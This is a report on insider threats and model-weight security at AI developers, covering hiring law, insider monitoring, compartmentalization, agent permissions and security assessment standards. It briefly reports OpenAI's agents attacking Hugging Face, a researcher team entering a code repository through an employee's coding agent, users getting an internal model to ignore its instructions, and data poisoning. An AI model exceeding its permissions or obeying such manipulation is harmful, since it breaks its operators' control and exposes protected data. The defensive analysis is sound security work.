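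Discrimination law leaves a private developer little room to select staff by national origin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from rejecting, dismissing or otherwise treating people worse because of their national origin. It makes an exception for someone who fails a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order. A voluntary standard such as SL5 is neither a statute nor an executive order, so a developer that follows it can't rely on the exception.

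In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from requiring citizenship, unless the requirement is a way of discriminating by national origin. But a section of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, separately bans employers from discriminating by citizenship when they hire or dismiss citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. It allows such discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection, though Title VII still covers them. A "citizens only" hiring policy for the team that handles model weights would therefore be risky without a government requirement.

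A safer approach is to ask everyone in the same job the same questions about foreign contacts, travel, money and outside work, and to record how each answer affects the decision. An American-born custodian with an undisclosed foreign consulting contract should then get the same scrutiny as a Chinese colleague who has one.

### The dispute over foreign nationals

The main argument for treating some foreign nationals more strictly is that their governments can pressure or reward them. A state can threaten relatives who live under its control, offer a career at home, or shelter someone who flees. Lyons says that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under a 2017 intelligence law if they refuse their government's requests, and that Chinese talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more. An employee who is loyal when hired can still come under this kind of pressure later.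 Foreign records are also harder for American investigators to check.

These are good reasons to ask about family and other ties, but citizenship is a poor guide to them, because an American citizen may have parents in China and a Chinese citizen may have no close relatives left there. In Lyons's own first example, from 2011, the Chinese wind-turbine company Sinovel recruited an employee of its American supplier, AMSC, to hand over source code. AMSC lost more than a billion dollars in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to under 300. A rule against hiring Chinese nationals would not have excluded the employee, Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer working in Austria.

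Excluding foreigners would also remove a large share of the people who build frontier models. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. According to the same data, 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

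These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would affect, because some researchers who were born or educated abroad are American citizens. Companies don't publish equivalent figures for their own staff, and the few dozen people who need direct access to weights may not resemble researchers who publish at conferences. A ban limited to custodians would exclude far fewer skilled people than a ban on all access to frontier models.

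The United States briefly tried the broader ban in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export rules to require a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees in the United States also lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, senators said the administration's recent actions on model access raised serious concerns about process, transparency and strategic effect.

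Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until industry objected. It argues that a ban would send researchers to foreign competitors, especially China, which actively recruits them. Researchers who leave also take their knowledge with them. In 1950, American officials revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

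Suspecting staff because of their national origin can also make a company less safe, because they may become afraid to report foreign contacts. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, ended in 2022 after critics said it had encouraged prejudice against people of Chinese descent. Several cases against academics had failed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. An employee who remembers those cases may decide that reporting a strange phone call from their home country is riskier than staying quiet.

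The access arithmetic gives another reason to doubt that excluding foreign nationals is the best method. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people with access are foreign nationals, each three times as likely to be compromised as an American colleague, and the average risk is still 1 in 1,000. Removing all 400 would lower the chance of at least one compromised insider from 63 to 28 percent. Cutting access to 50 people with the same mix of nationalities would lower it to 4.9 percent, and the other 950 could keep doing work that doesn't need the weights. The threefold difference is invented, but it would have to be far larger before excluding foreign nationals worked better than cutting access.

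Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the deepest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. American arms-export rules already let some companies screen employees this way, checking for substantive contacts with particular countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, without treating nationality alone as disqualifying. Some people would still fail, such as a candidate for weight custodian whose close relative is within a hostile state's reach. The SL5 draft has not yet settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Until it does, a developer that can't verify someone's history can give that person research work outside the enclave, where a mistake about their loyalty would not expose the weights.

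## Detecting insiders and limiting what each person can learn

Between background checks, a company must rely on an employee's behaviour and other people's reports to find out that the employee has started stealing. It uses an insider-threat programme to collect this information and decide how to respond. Any such programme will miss some insiders, so the company also has to limit how much one person could give away.

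AI companies are hiring quickly for this work. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, counts 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) gives 22 for OpenAI, up from nine in 2025. These figures reflect the companies' concern but don't measure their security. In December, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that both companies were at or just below SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

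### Who runs the programme and what it watches

The signs of a theft often turn up in different departments. The security team can see that an engineer copied thousands of files, the personnel department knows that he has just resigned, and the guards know that he came in on Sunday night. A lawyer has to say what the company may collect and whom it must tell. The programme therefore needs someone from each of these groups and one named person in charge. According to Huxiu, OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator to work with personnel, legal and IT staff, and with the police if necessary. A training site should probably add an experienced researcher, who can tell whether an odd experiment is a cause for concern.

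None of these people needs to browse everyone's records. The personnel department can answer a question about one case, such as whether someone has resigned, without handing over its files.

Some monitoring software collects security logs from across the company in one place, and some checks for sensitive data leaving. A third kind tracks each account's normal activity and flags sudden changes. It can miss slow theft, because an account that uploads a few files every week for a year, as Linwei Ding's roughly did, may come to look normal. So the company also needs fixed rules, such as an alarm for any upload of chip designs to a personal account.

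The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* makes monitoring stricter as access increases, from periodic checks at SenL-1 to intensive monitoring of how people use the most restricted systems. Several signs in this table come from the Ding and Alfozan cases.

| What the programme notices | Possible innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies far more files than usual | A deadline or a new project | Compare the files with the person's current task |
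| A badge opens a door while its owner's laptop connects from abroad | The laptop's traffic goes through a foreign server | Look at camera footage of the door |
| Someone keeps visiting a room that their job doesn't involve | Meetings that a colleague booked | Check the room bookings |
| Someone asks an internal AI tool about projects they don't work on | Curiosity, or a planned change of team | Read the rest of the conversation |
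| Someone has an outside job they never disclosed | They misunderstood the rule | Ask them |

The programme has to cover executives too, since they know the most and can overrule the people watching them. Huxiu reports that security teams have no veto and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. The percentage is probably a rough estimate, but the problem is plausible. One solution is to let the head of the programme report directly to a board member when a case involves senior management.

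### Why most flags are wrong

As with screening, insiders are so rare that most of the people whom monitoring flags are honest. Suppose a site has 2,000 staff, two of whom are insiders. A test catches 90 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- False alarms: 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20
- Share of flags that are correct: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 20) ≈ 8 percent

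For half the flags to be correct, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest person in a thousand. Software that looks for unusual behaviour is unlikely to be that accurate at a company where people's work changes every few weeks.

Monitoring also applies the test repeatedly. If the test runs monthly and its errors are independent, it will flag about one in nine honest employees at least once a year. If the company treated each of them as a suspect, staff would soon hate the programme.

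A second check greatly increases the share of flagged people who are insiders. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 1.6 insiders and 0.2 honest people will fail both, so 89 percent of those who fail both are insiders. However, flagging only people who fail both raises the chance of missing a given insider from 10 to 19 percent. Real checks are also rarely independent. An engineer who works at night before a deadline may trigger one alarm for odd hours and another for large downloads, both for the same innocent reason. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the person's assigned work or a camera recording.

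### Suspending access without assuming guilt

A single flag usually justifies only a discreet check of records the company already has. If those records don't explain the flag, someone can ask the employee an ordinary question about the work. The company should interview colleagues only when it has stronger evidence, because they would learn from the interview whom it suspects.

If an account starts copying weights, there isn't time to investigate first, so the system should block the transfer at once and let people review it afterwards. Blocking one transfer for an hour does an honest engineer little harm.

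A longer suspension should remove only the access that could cause serious damage, such as permission to read weights or approve drives for removal. The employee should keep their salary, email and other work. The company can tell them in writing that it is reviewing the access, has reached no conclusion and will decide by a certain date. The employee needs a chance to explain, and someone other than the investigator should make the decision. If the explanation is sound, the company should restore the access and keep the episode out of performance reviews.

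Colleagues will still notice that someone has lost access, but mandatory holidays and rotation of duties could help with this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list them among measures for resisting state attackers, because irregularities may surface when the usual person is away. If every weight custodian gives up access for two weeks twice a year, a suspension can also pass for an ordinary break.

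### Training people to report approaches

An intelligence officer who wants to recruit an engineer may start with small talk far from the office, where the company has no logs. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal described how OpenAI prepares its staff for this, and Mint republished the story as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. In one training scenario, a spy posing as a fellow parent at a San Francisco playground befriends an employee and gradually asks about their work.

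OpenAI also warns its employees about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and attempts at seduction. In one training story, spies sent a blond woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declined, they sent a redheaded woman, and then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, though the source gives far less detail about their training.

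OpenAI also tells staff not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. These habits take almost no effort and protect secrets short enough to write on a whiteboard.

The reporting doesn't show whether the training works. A company could test this by hiring someone to make harmless approaches to staff who have agreed in advance to be tested at some point, then counting how many of them report the approach. It should use the results to improve the training, not to punish individuals, or employees will learn to hide their mistakes.

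Reports are more useful when combined. If one custodian describes a friendly stranger at a playground, the stranger is probably just friendly, but if three custodians describe the same person, the company has a strong lead. The same stranger may also be talking to staff at a rival. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among areas of AI security work.

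Some insiders intend to deceive the company from the start. Anthropic said in a filing before its stock-market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Training may help employees notice a planted colleague who keeps asking about other people's projects.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

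Even a good programme may detect a thief only after the theft, so it matters how much the thief could learn beforehand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, deals with this problem. It draws on 20 experts in AI research and security, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco, and lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for model weights in 2024.

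Six of the 44 are specific to know-how, and most involve watching or talking to people. Five are former employees, spying inside the building, spying outside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in conversation. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later reveals information about the company's methods. The experts rated recruitment and other human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

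Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

- how complex it is
- how many people need it for their work
- where it is kept
- whether outsiders can infer it from the way the model behaves

One study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company's most valuable technique may be one that an engineer can remember after hearing it once.

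Know-how also spreads because people need it for their work. Engineers need to understand a technique to use it, and managers need to understand it to decide what to fund. A company can lock one copy of the weights in an enclave and let hundreds of people use the model through a narrow interface, but it has no similar way to let people use a technique without learning how it works.

### Dividing up what people know

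The main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing information into groups and letting each person see only the groups they need. RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five classes of attacker and add to the measures that protect weights.

| Level | How the company divides know-how | What else changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Few changes beyond the basic protection for weights |
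| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | Behaviour monitoring, spot checks, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of social media and publications |
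| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected insights, travel restrictions, possibly living on site |

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. They don't say which insights deserve protection.

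Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 20 valuable techniques. If everyone can read everything, one dishonest researcher can take all 20. If the company splits them into ten compartments of 100 researchers and two techniques each, one dishonest researcher can take only two, and a state that wanted all 20 would need ten recruits.

The same division makes it harder to combine ideas. Twenty techniques form 190 possible pairs, but only ten pairs fall within one compartment, so no ordinary researcher knows both techniques in any of the other 180. The company can appoint a few people to look across compartments, but they become the most valuable people to recruit. At ISL5, even these people would have to choose one top compartment.

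RAND's experts disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, but they mostly agreed that security is needed and that strong security would be expensive. Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how valuable the technique it protects is, and for how long. A compartment that delays the company's own researchers by a month is probably not worthwhile if rivals will discover the technique within two months anyway.

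ISL4 also includes "canary traps", in which the company plants misinformation to trace leaks. Usually, each reader gets a slightly different version of a document, so a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Versions of a research document should differ in their wording, not their results. Otherwise an honest colleague may spend a week on an experiment based on false results.

### Restricted project groups at AI companies

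City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, published in July 2025, describes how OpenAI has used "information tenting" for some of its most sensitive work, such as o1, a model codenamed Strawberry. Only staff formally "read in" to a project may see or discuss it. OpenAI also moved sensitive projects to computers without an internet connection and introduced fingerprint scans.

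City AM reports that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but does not say by how much. OpenAI still released o1 in 2024, so work of this kind can succeed under secrecy. Nobody outside the company can tell whether open discussion would have produced the model sooner.

The tents evidently didn't cover everything, because employees still complained about the widely readable code repository. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract researchers used to the openness of universities. Closing down discussion may therefore drive researchers away as well as slow their work.

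By November 2026 the divisions were physical too. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers help only if what people say inside doesn't get out. Executives discuss many projects in one meeting, so a conference room like the one at OpenAI is a good place to put a recorder.

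### AI agents as account holders

Companies that build AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) increasingly give them accounts. The agents read code, search documents and run experiments. An agent can do the same kinds of damage as a human insider if it misbehaves, if an outsider takes control of it, or if it answers a question from someone who shouldn't know the answer.

The last possibility can undo compartmentalization without anyone breaking in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal tool with broad access may reveal information to users who aren't authorized to see it. If a search assistant can read all ten compartments in the earlier example, every employee who can question it may learn all 20 techniques. The assistant should retrieve only what the person asking may already read, and the storage system should enforce this limit because a user may get the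 model to ignore an instruction.

A company first needs a list of its agents. Each entry should include the person responsible for the agent, its task, its permissions and the date they expire. If no one is responsible for an agent, it can keep its access long after the project ends, like a former employee who still has a badge.

Permission to read something should also be separate from permission to change it. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, makes this point about the Hacktron break-in at OpenAI. The researchers got into the main code repository through an employee's coding agent in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. If an agent can propose changes but not approve them, a person who reads each proposal has a chance to catch a bad one.

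The logs should record what each agent read, changed and sent, and on whose behalf, and should be stored where no agent can edit them. They should include messages between agents, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged so many. People can't review all of this. If 1,000 agents each take 10,000 actions a day, a test that wrongly flags one action in a thousand will produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Strict permissions therefore matter more for agents than for people. But a company can pause an agent on weak evidence, because a false alarm won't damage anyone's career.

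Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and wanted permissions that are narrow and easy to audit. One co-author helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, though the ranking came from the experts. The priority seems right, since companies are giving agents more work every month.

### Privacy, trust and whistleblowing

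Staff are more likely to accept monitoring if they know what it covers. A company can limit it to work accounts, devices and buildings, publish a list of the types of data it collects, and delete records it no longer needs. It should also log every search that investigators make, because a spy or a jealous colleague could misuse access to everyone's messages.

The false alarms may fall mostly on foreign staff. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 staff are foreign nationals, and the software treats foreign travel and late-night calls abroad as warning signs. If it wrongly flags 3 percent of the foreign nationals and a third of a percent of everyone else, the foreign nationals will account for 15 of the 20 false alarms, even if they are no more likely than their colleagues to be insiders. City AM mentions growing concern about xenophobia in technology companies, where many staff are of Asian descent.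 A company should count its false alarms by group and drop any warning sign that mostly picks out people with families overseas.

The most serious drawback of secrecy is that it can hide danger. A researcher who sees only one compartment may not realise that a technique there is unsafe when combined with one used elsewhere. Someone who does notice a problem may not know whom they are allowed to tell. Monitoring makes reporting even harder, because an employee who contacts a regulator from a work laptop leaves a record that the company can read.

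Employees have reason to doubt that speaking up will help. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security around the company's models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Straits Times. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. Until 2024, OpenAI also had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, with their vested shares at stake. The company dropped the practice after the press reported it.

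It can be hard to tell whether a company dismissed an employee for leaking information or for raising a security concern. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, the year after he wrote his memo about Chinese spying, and accused him of leaking information. He says the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but his dismissal may discourage other employees from sending similar memos.

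RAND includes whistleblower protection among the basic measures, at ISL2. This makes sense for security alone, because an employee who can safely report a danger has less reason to take documents to a journalist. The reporting channel should be outside the systems that the insider-threat programme monitors, and should lead to someone who doesn't work under the executives concerned. Safety staff also need the right to enter any compartment, so that secrecy can't keep a dangerous project from review.

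Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bans retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but many dangerous practices are legal. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, or to managers who can investigate it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

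The act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or a technician who sees a colleague bypass the outgoing data limit. A developer can extend the same protection to them by writing it into every confidentiality agreement on the site.

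## Checking that the security works

A technician who reports that a colleague bypassed the outgoing data limit has found a case where practice at the site departs from the security plan. An assessor looks for such cases deliberately, so that the company can fix them before a thief uses them.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) distinguishes the strength of a safeguard from the confidence that it works. A mantrap is a strong safeguard, but a company that has never tried to open both doors at once has little reason to believe its mantrap works.

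### From a claim to evidence

An assessor starts with something the company has written down and works towards evidence that it is true:

1. Define the boundary, meaning the buildings, machines, people and models that the claim covers.
2. Select the security controls that are supposed to make the claim true.
3. Inspect the records those controls produce.
4. Interview the staff who operate them.
5. Test the doors and networks directly.
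6. Run an authorized mock attack.
7. Test again after the company has repaired what failed.

TechTarget's *How to construct an effective security controls evaluation* suggests asking whether each control is in place, works and covers the right systems. It also recommends judging how reliable the process behind each control is. For example, a weekly access review may work now but fail when the one diligent engineer it depends on changes jobs.

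One control can require several tests. The software company GitLab (2026) found that NIST's single control for managing accounts covers at least six activities, such as creating, removing and reviewing accounts. Each activity has its own owner and needs its own evidence. GitLab also warns against adopting controls that a company doesn't need, because staff find ways around rules that seem pointless.

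### Who can really read the weights

Suppose a developer claims that only 50 people can read the weights of its best model. The assessor first has to define "can read". A reasonable definition is that nobody else can get a usable copy unless one of the 50 approves it. The claim should cover every checkpoint and fine-tuned version, on every machine the company owns or rents.

Relevant controls include encryption and role-based access, which RAND lists for model weights. The access list will probably have 50 names, but the assessor has to look for people who could read the weights without being on the list.

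| Possible exception | How it adds readers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Several people share a password, or a former employee's login still works | Match every account to one current employee |
| Administrators | They can add themselves to the list or reset a listed person's password | List everyone who can change permissions |
| Contractors | They maintain servers through a remote-control processor that bypasses the operating system | List everyone who can log in to those processors |
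| Backups | The copy has its own permissions and its own key | Search storage for very large files and find out who can decrypt them |
| Service machines | A program that loads the weights runs whatever code its owners give it | List everyone who can change the program or log in to the machine |
| AI agents | An agent with access may act for anyone who can instruct it | List everyone who can give it tasks |

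In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson explain that a server's baseboard management controller, the processor used for remote control, can restart the server and change its firmware. They also warn that an accelerator may keep traces of one job in its memory when the next job starts. If the enclave shares accelerators with other work, the assessor should run a harmless job after a protected one and check the memory for data from the protected job.

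A good way to find everyone who could gain access to the weights is to start with each copy and work outwards. For each copy, the assessor lists who can read it, who can change that access list, and who controls the machine that enforces the list. The assessor then asks the same questions about each new name or account, and stops when a full round adds nobody.

Suppose this search finds two former employees with working logins, six administrators, four contractors, five backup operators and 12 engineers who can change a program that loads the weights. If none of these 29 people is on the 50-person access list, 79 people can read the weights. With a 1 in 1,000 risk per person, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 4.9 to 7.6 percent. The developer can remove the extra 29 people's access or require one of the 50 to approve what they do. It could also correct its claim to 79,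 which would make the claim accurate but not reduce the risk.

If the logs show a read by a 51st person, the claim that only 50 people have read access is false. A year of reads by the same 50 people doesn't prove the claim, because someone else may have permission that they have never used.

Interviews can uncover arrangements that nobody wrote down. The most useful question to ask an engineer is probably what happened the last time a server failed at three in the morning. The answer may involve an emergency account, or a colleague who read out a password over the phone. The assessor should interview night staff as well as managers, and ask them to demonstrate procedures instead of describing them.

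### Testing doors and networks

The assessor can test access to the weights without handling the weights themselves. The company stores a large file of random numbers beside the weights, with the same permissions and encryption. Testers then try to read the file from accounts that should not have access, such as those of an ordinary researcher, a repair contractor and someone who left last week.

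The same file can test the outgoing data limit. At 10 kilobytes a second, 36 megabytes should take an hour to leave the enclave. If it arrives in ten minutes, the limit isn't working or the file left by a route the limit doesn't cover. The testers should repeat this with several transfers at once, since the limit has to apply to all exits combined.

Testers can try an expired badge at the doors, send two people into a mantrap together and carry in a spare drive. They can also open a fire exit without warning and time the guards, so that the site's plan can use a measured response time instead of an assumed one. They could also leave a dummy recorder in a conference room. The company can then use the time staff take to find it to estimate roughly how much a real one could have captured.

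Some results come from the machines under test, so they are unreliable if an attacker already controls those machines. Guo and Tomlinson point out that firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. A compromised server could therefore report no problems. Attestation by the chip is better evidence, and the assessor can also read the firmware of the most important machines with separate equipment.

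### Mock attacks

Tests of individual safeguards can miss an attack that combines several small weaknesses. In a mock attack, often called a red-team exercise, skilled testers get a goal, such as copying a dummy file, and choose how to reach it.

Testers who try to break into a site need written permission from everyone with authority over it. In 2019, police arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired the firm, but county officials said the state had no right to authorize a break-in at their building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI developer that rents space could cause the same confusion if it doesn't get the landlord's permission.

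A few people at the site should know about the exercise so that they can stop it if guards draw weapons or a test threatens the cooling. Nobody else should know, because staff who expect a test will be more alert than usual. The rules should ban real threats, bribes and approaches to employees' families. The exercise therefore can't fully test the site's defenses against a foreign intelligence service, which would use all three.

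Testers can start with an insider's access. The company can give them an employee's laptop, or let one of them work as a contractor for a month, and see how far they get. This saves the weeks that a patient attacker would spend getting in, and it tests the inner defences even when the outer ones are good.

A successful mock attack is much stronger evidence of weak security than a failed one is of good security. Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's code within 72 hours, which showed that a small team could get in. Had they failed, that would have shown little about whether an OC3 attacker with more people, time and money would also fail.

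Repeated failures are more informative, though less than one might expect. Suppose *n* independent mock attacks all fail. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If every test attack fails, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on an attack's chance of success is 63 percent after three attacks, 26 percent after ten and about 10 percent after 30. Few companies will pay for 30 serious attacks. The attempts are also rarely independent, because testers from the same firm tend to try the same methods.

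A company can't stage an OC5 operation, but it can test parts of one by giving a smaller team some of what a state might have obtained, such as the site's source code, a stolen signing key or a cooperative insider. If the team still can't get a dummy file out, the remaining defences are probably strong, provided the company guessed correctly what a state would have.

### Repairs and repeated tests

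After someone fixes a weakness, a different person should repeat the original attack and then try a variation. For example, if a former employee's login still worked, deleting it fixes only that account, so the assessor also needs to check whether the departure process now removes the logins of others who leave.

Even a perfect audit result goes out of date. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits check a site at a single moment, while large AI data centres have hardware failures every day, and sometimes every hour. Each failure can bring a technician, a replacement part and a temporary change to the settings. If two people a month gain access to the weights by mistake, a list of who has access that was correct at the start of January will be wrong by 24 names at the end of December.

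Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend building continuous checks into a data centre from the start. To check the 50-person claim, a program could repeat the search for possible readers every night and raise an alarm if it found more than 50. An assessor would still need to visit, because the program can search only the machines on its list.

### RAND's SL3 framework

An assessor also needs an agreed list of controls, or each company will choose the ones it already has. On 25 August 2026, RAND published such a list for SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. The list, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

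At that pace, a company would complete between five and ten controls a week. This may be realistic for a company that already follows SP 800-53, since it would have many of the controls or similar ones. It will be harder for one that has to reorganise its code, buildings and staff access at once. The six-to-12-month timeline is a design goal that no company has yet tried to meet.

RAND's list of 31 attack vectors is manageable because it focuses on highly feasible attacks, but feasibility was a matter of expert judgement, which is least reliable for physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. A developer should therefore check the list against its own site before relying on it. For example, if a company rents half a building in a busy city, physical intrusion there may be more feasible than RAND's experts judged.

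The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has a different purpose and is much less mature.

| | RAND's SL3 framework | SL5 draft | NIST's SP 800-239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect weights from organised crime and insiders | Prepare for top-priority operations by the most capable states | Analyse threats to AI computing environments |
| Contents | 262 controls | 43 controls, mainly those that take years to prepare | Threats and general recommendations |
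| Time needed | Six to 12 months | Years of preparation, then activation within six months | None given |
| Status | Published in August 2026 | Version 0.1, published in March 2026 | Initial public draft, published in July 2026 |

The smaller number of controls doesn't make SL5 easier to meet, because the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists mainly what is new or different at that level. The standard states that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary. A detailed comparison with Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information, is planned. Until it is added, no assessor can certify a site as SL5 by checking only the 43 controls.

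Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, though they and their companies do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement makes the final requirements more likely to be practical, but it also gives the companies some influence over the standard that others may use to judge them.

For now, SL3 is the more useful of the two for an assessment. An independent team could check the 262 controls and confirm or correct the Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

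### NIST's draft and workshop

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's first contribution is SP 800-239, a joint effort by its computer security staff and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. They describe the threats to each and recommend measures such as human approval for critical actions and continuous verification of every user and device.

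An assessor can use the zones to set a boundary, but not to pass or fail a site, because the draft has no list of requirements to test against. It also omits personnel security, supply-chain security and the physical protections that NIST has left to a separate initiative, so a site could follow every recommendation and still let an unauthorized person in through the loading dock.

The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the draft treats security as a shared duty of operators, tenants and model owners but covers operators in the most detail. A developer in a rented data centre should therefore write down who is responsible for each control before an assessment begins. Otherwise, the developer and the operator may each assume that the other checks the backup system.

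Guo and Tomlinson's draft came out on 27 July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. The draft is voluntary for private companies and is not yet a final standard. Wiley expects the final version to influence federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

Five days before the draft appeared, NIST (2026) opened a two-day workshop with a much wider scope. Speakers presented the SL3 framework, the SL5 draft and CAISI's own framework for data-centre standards. One session covered building, power and physical security, including a talk on adapting the ICD 705 rules for secret facilities to AI sites. A discussion group also covered personnel. SP 800-239 omits these subjects, but NIST has at least begun to gather expertise on them.

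A speaker from the University of Bristol described adopting the British government's Cyber Assessment Framework for an AI supercomputer. A university machine faces less danger than a frontier training site, but assessing one is a good way to learn how well the framework suits this kind of hardware.

### What outsiders can check

Customers, journalists and most officials can't test the security of a company's sites, so they have to rely on what the company publishes and on the few outsiders it lets in.

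When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how its safeguards performed in tests. The card may also name the security standard the company applies. This is useful because others can later show that the company broke its word, but the company wrote the card itself. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more independent, since METR is a separate organisation and published its own findings. But it examined how OpenAI's agents behaved and did not assess the site's security as a whole.

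Independent ratings cover more companies, but they rely mainly on documents. Stelling and colleagues gave a reason for each of their 780 scores and quoted the 12 companies' safety frameworks, so readers can check their judgement. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Score from combining the best practices | Median company |
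|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks, including information security | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. That is worrying, although some may have auditors whom their frameworks don't mention. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with excellent physical security would therefore score badly if its framework was vague.

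The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas, including practices outside the frameworks. Neither rating involves trying to break in, so both are better at showing which companies explain their practices than which could keep out a thief.

### Why business certificates prove little about states

Business customers usually ask an AI company for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm reports on controls that the company has described. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that the company has a system for managing security risks, within a scope that the company chooses. That scope may cover the service that customers use but leave out the cluster where researchers train the next model.

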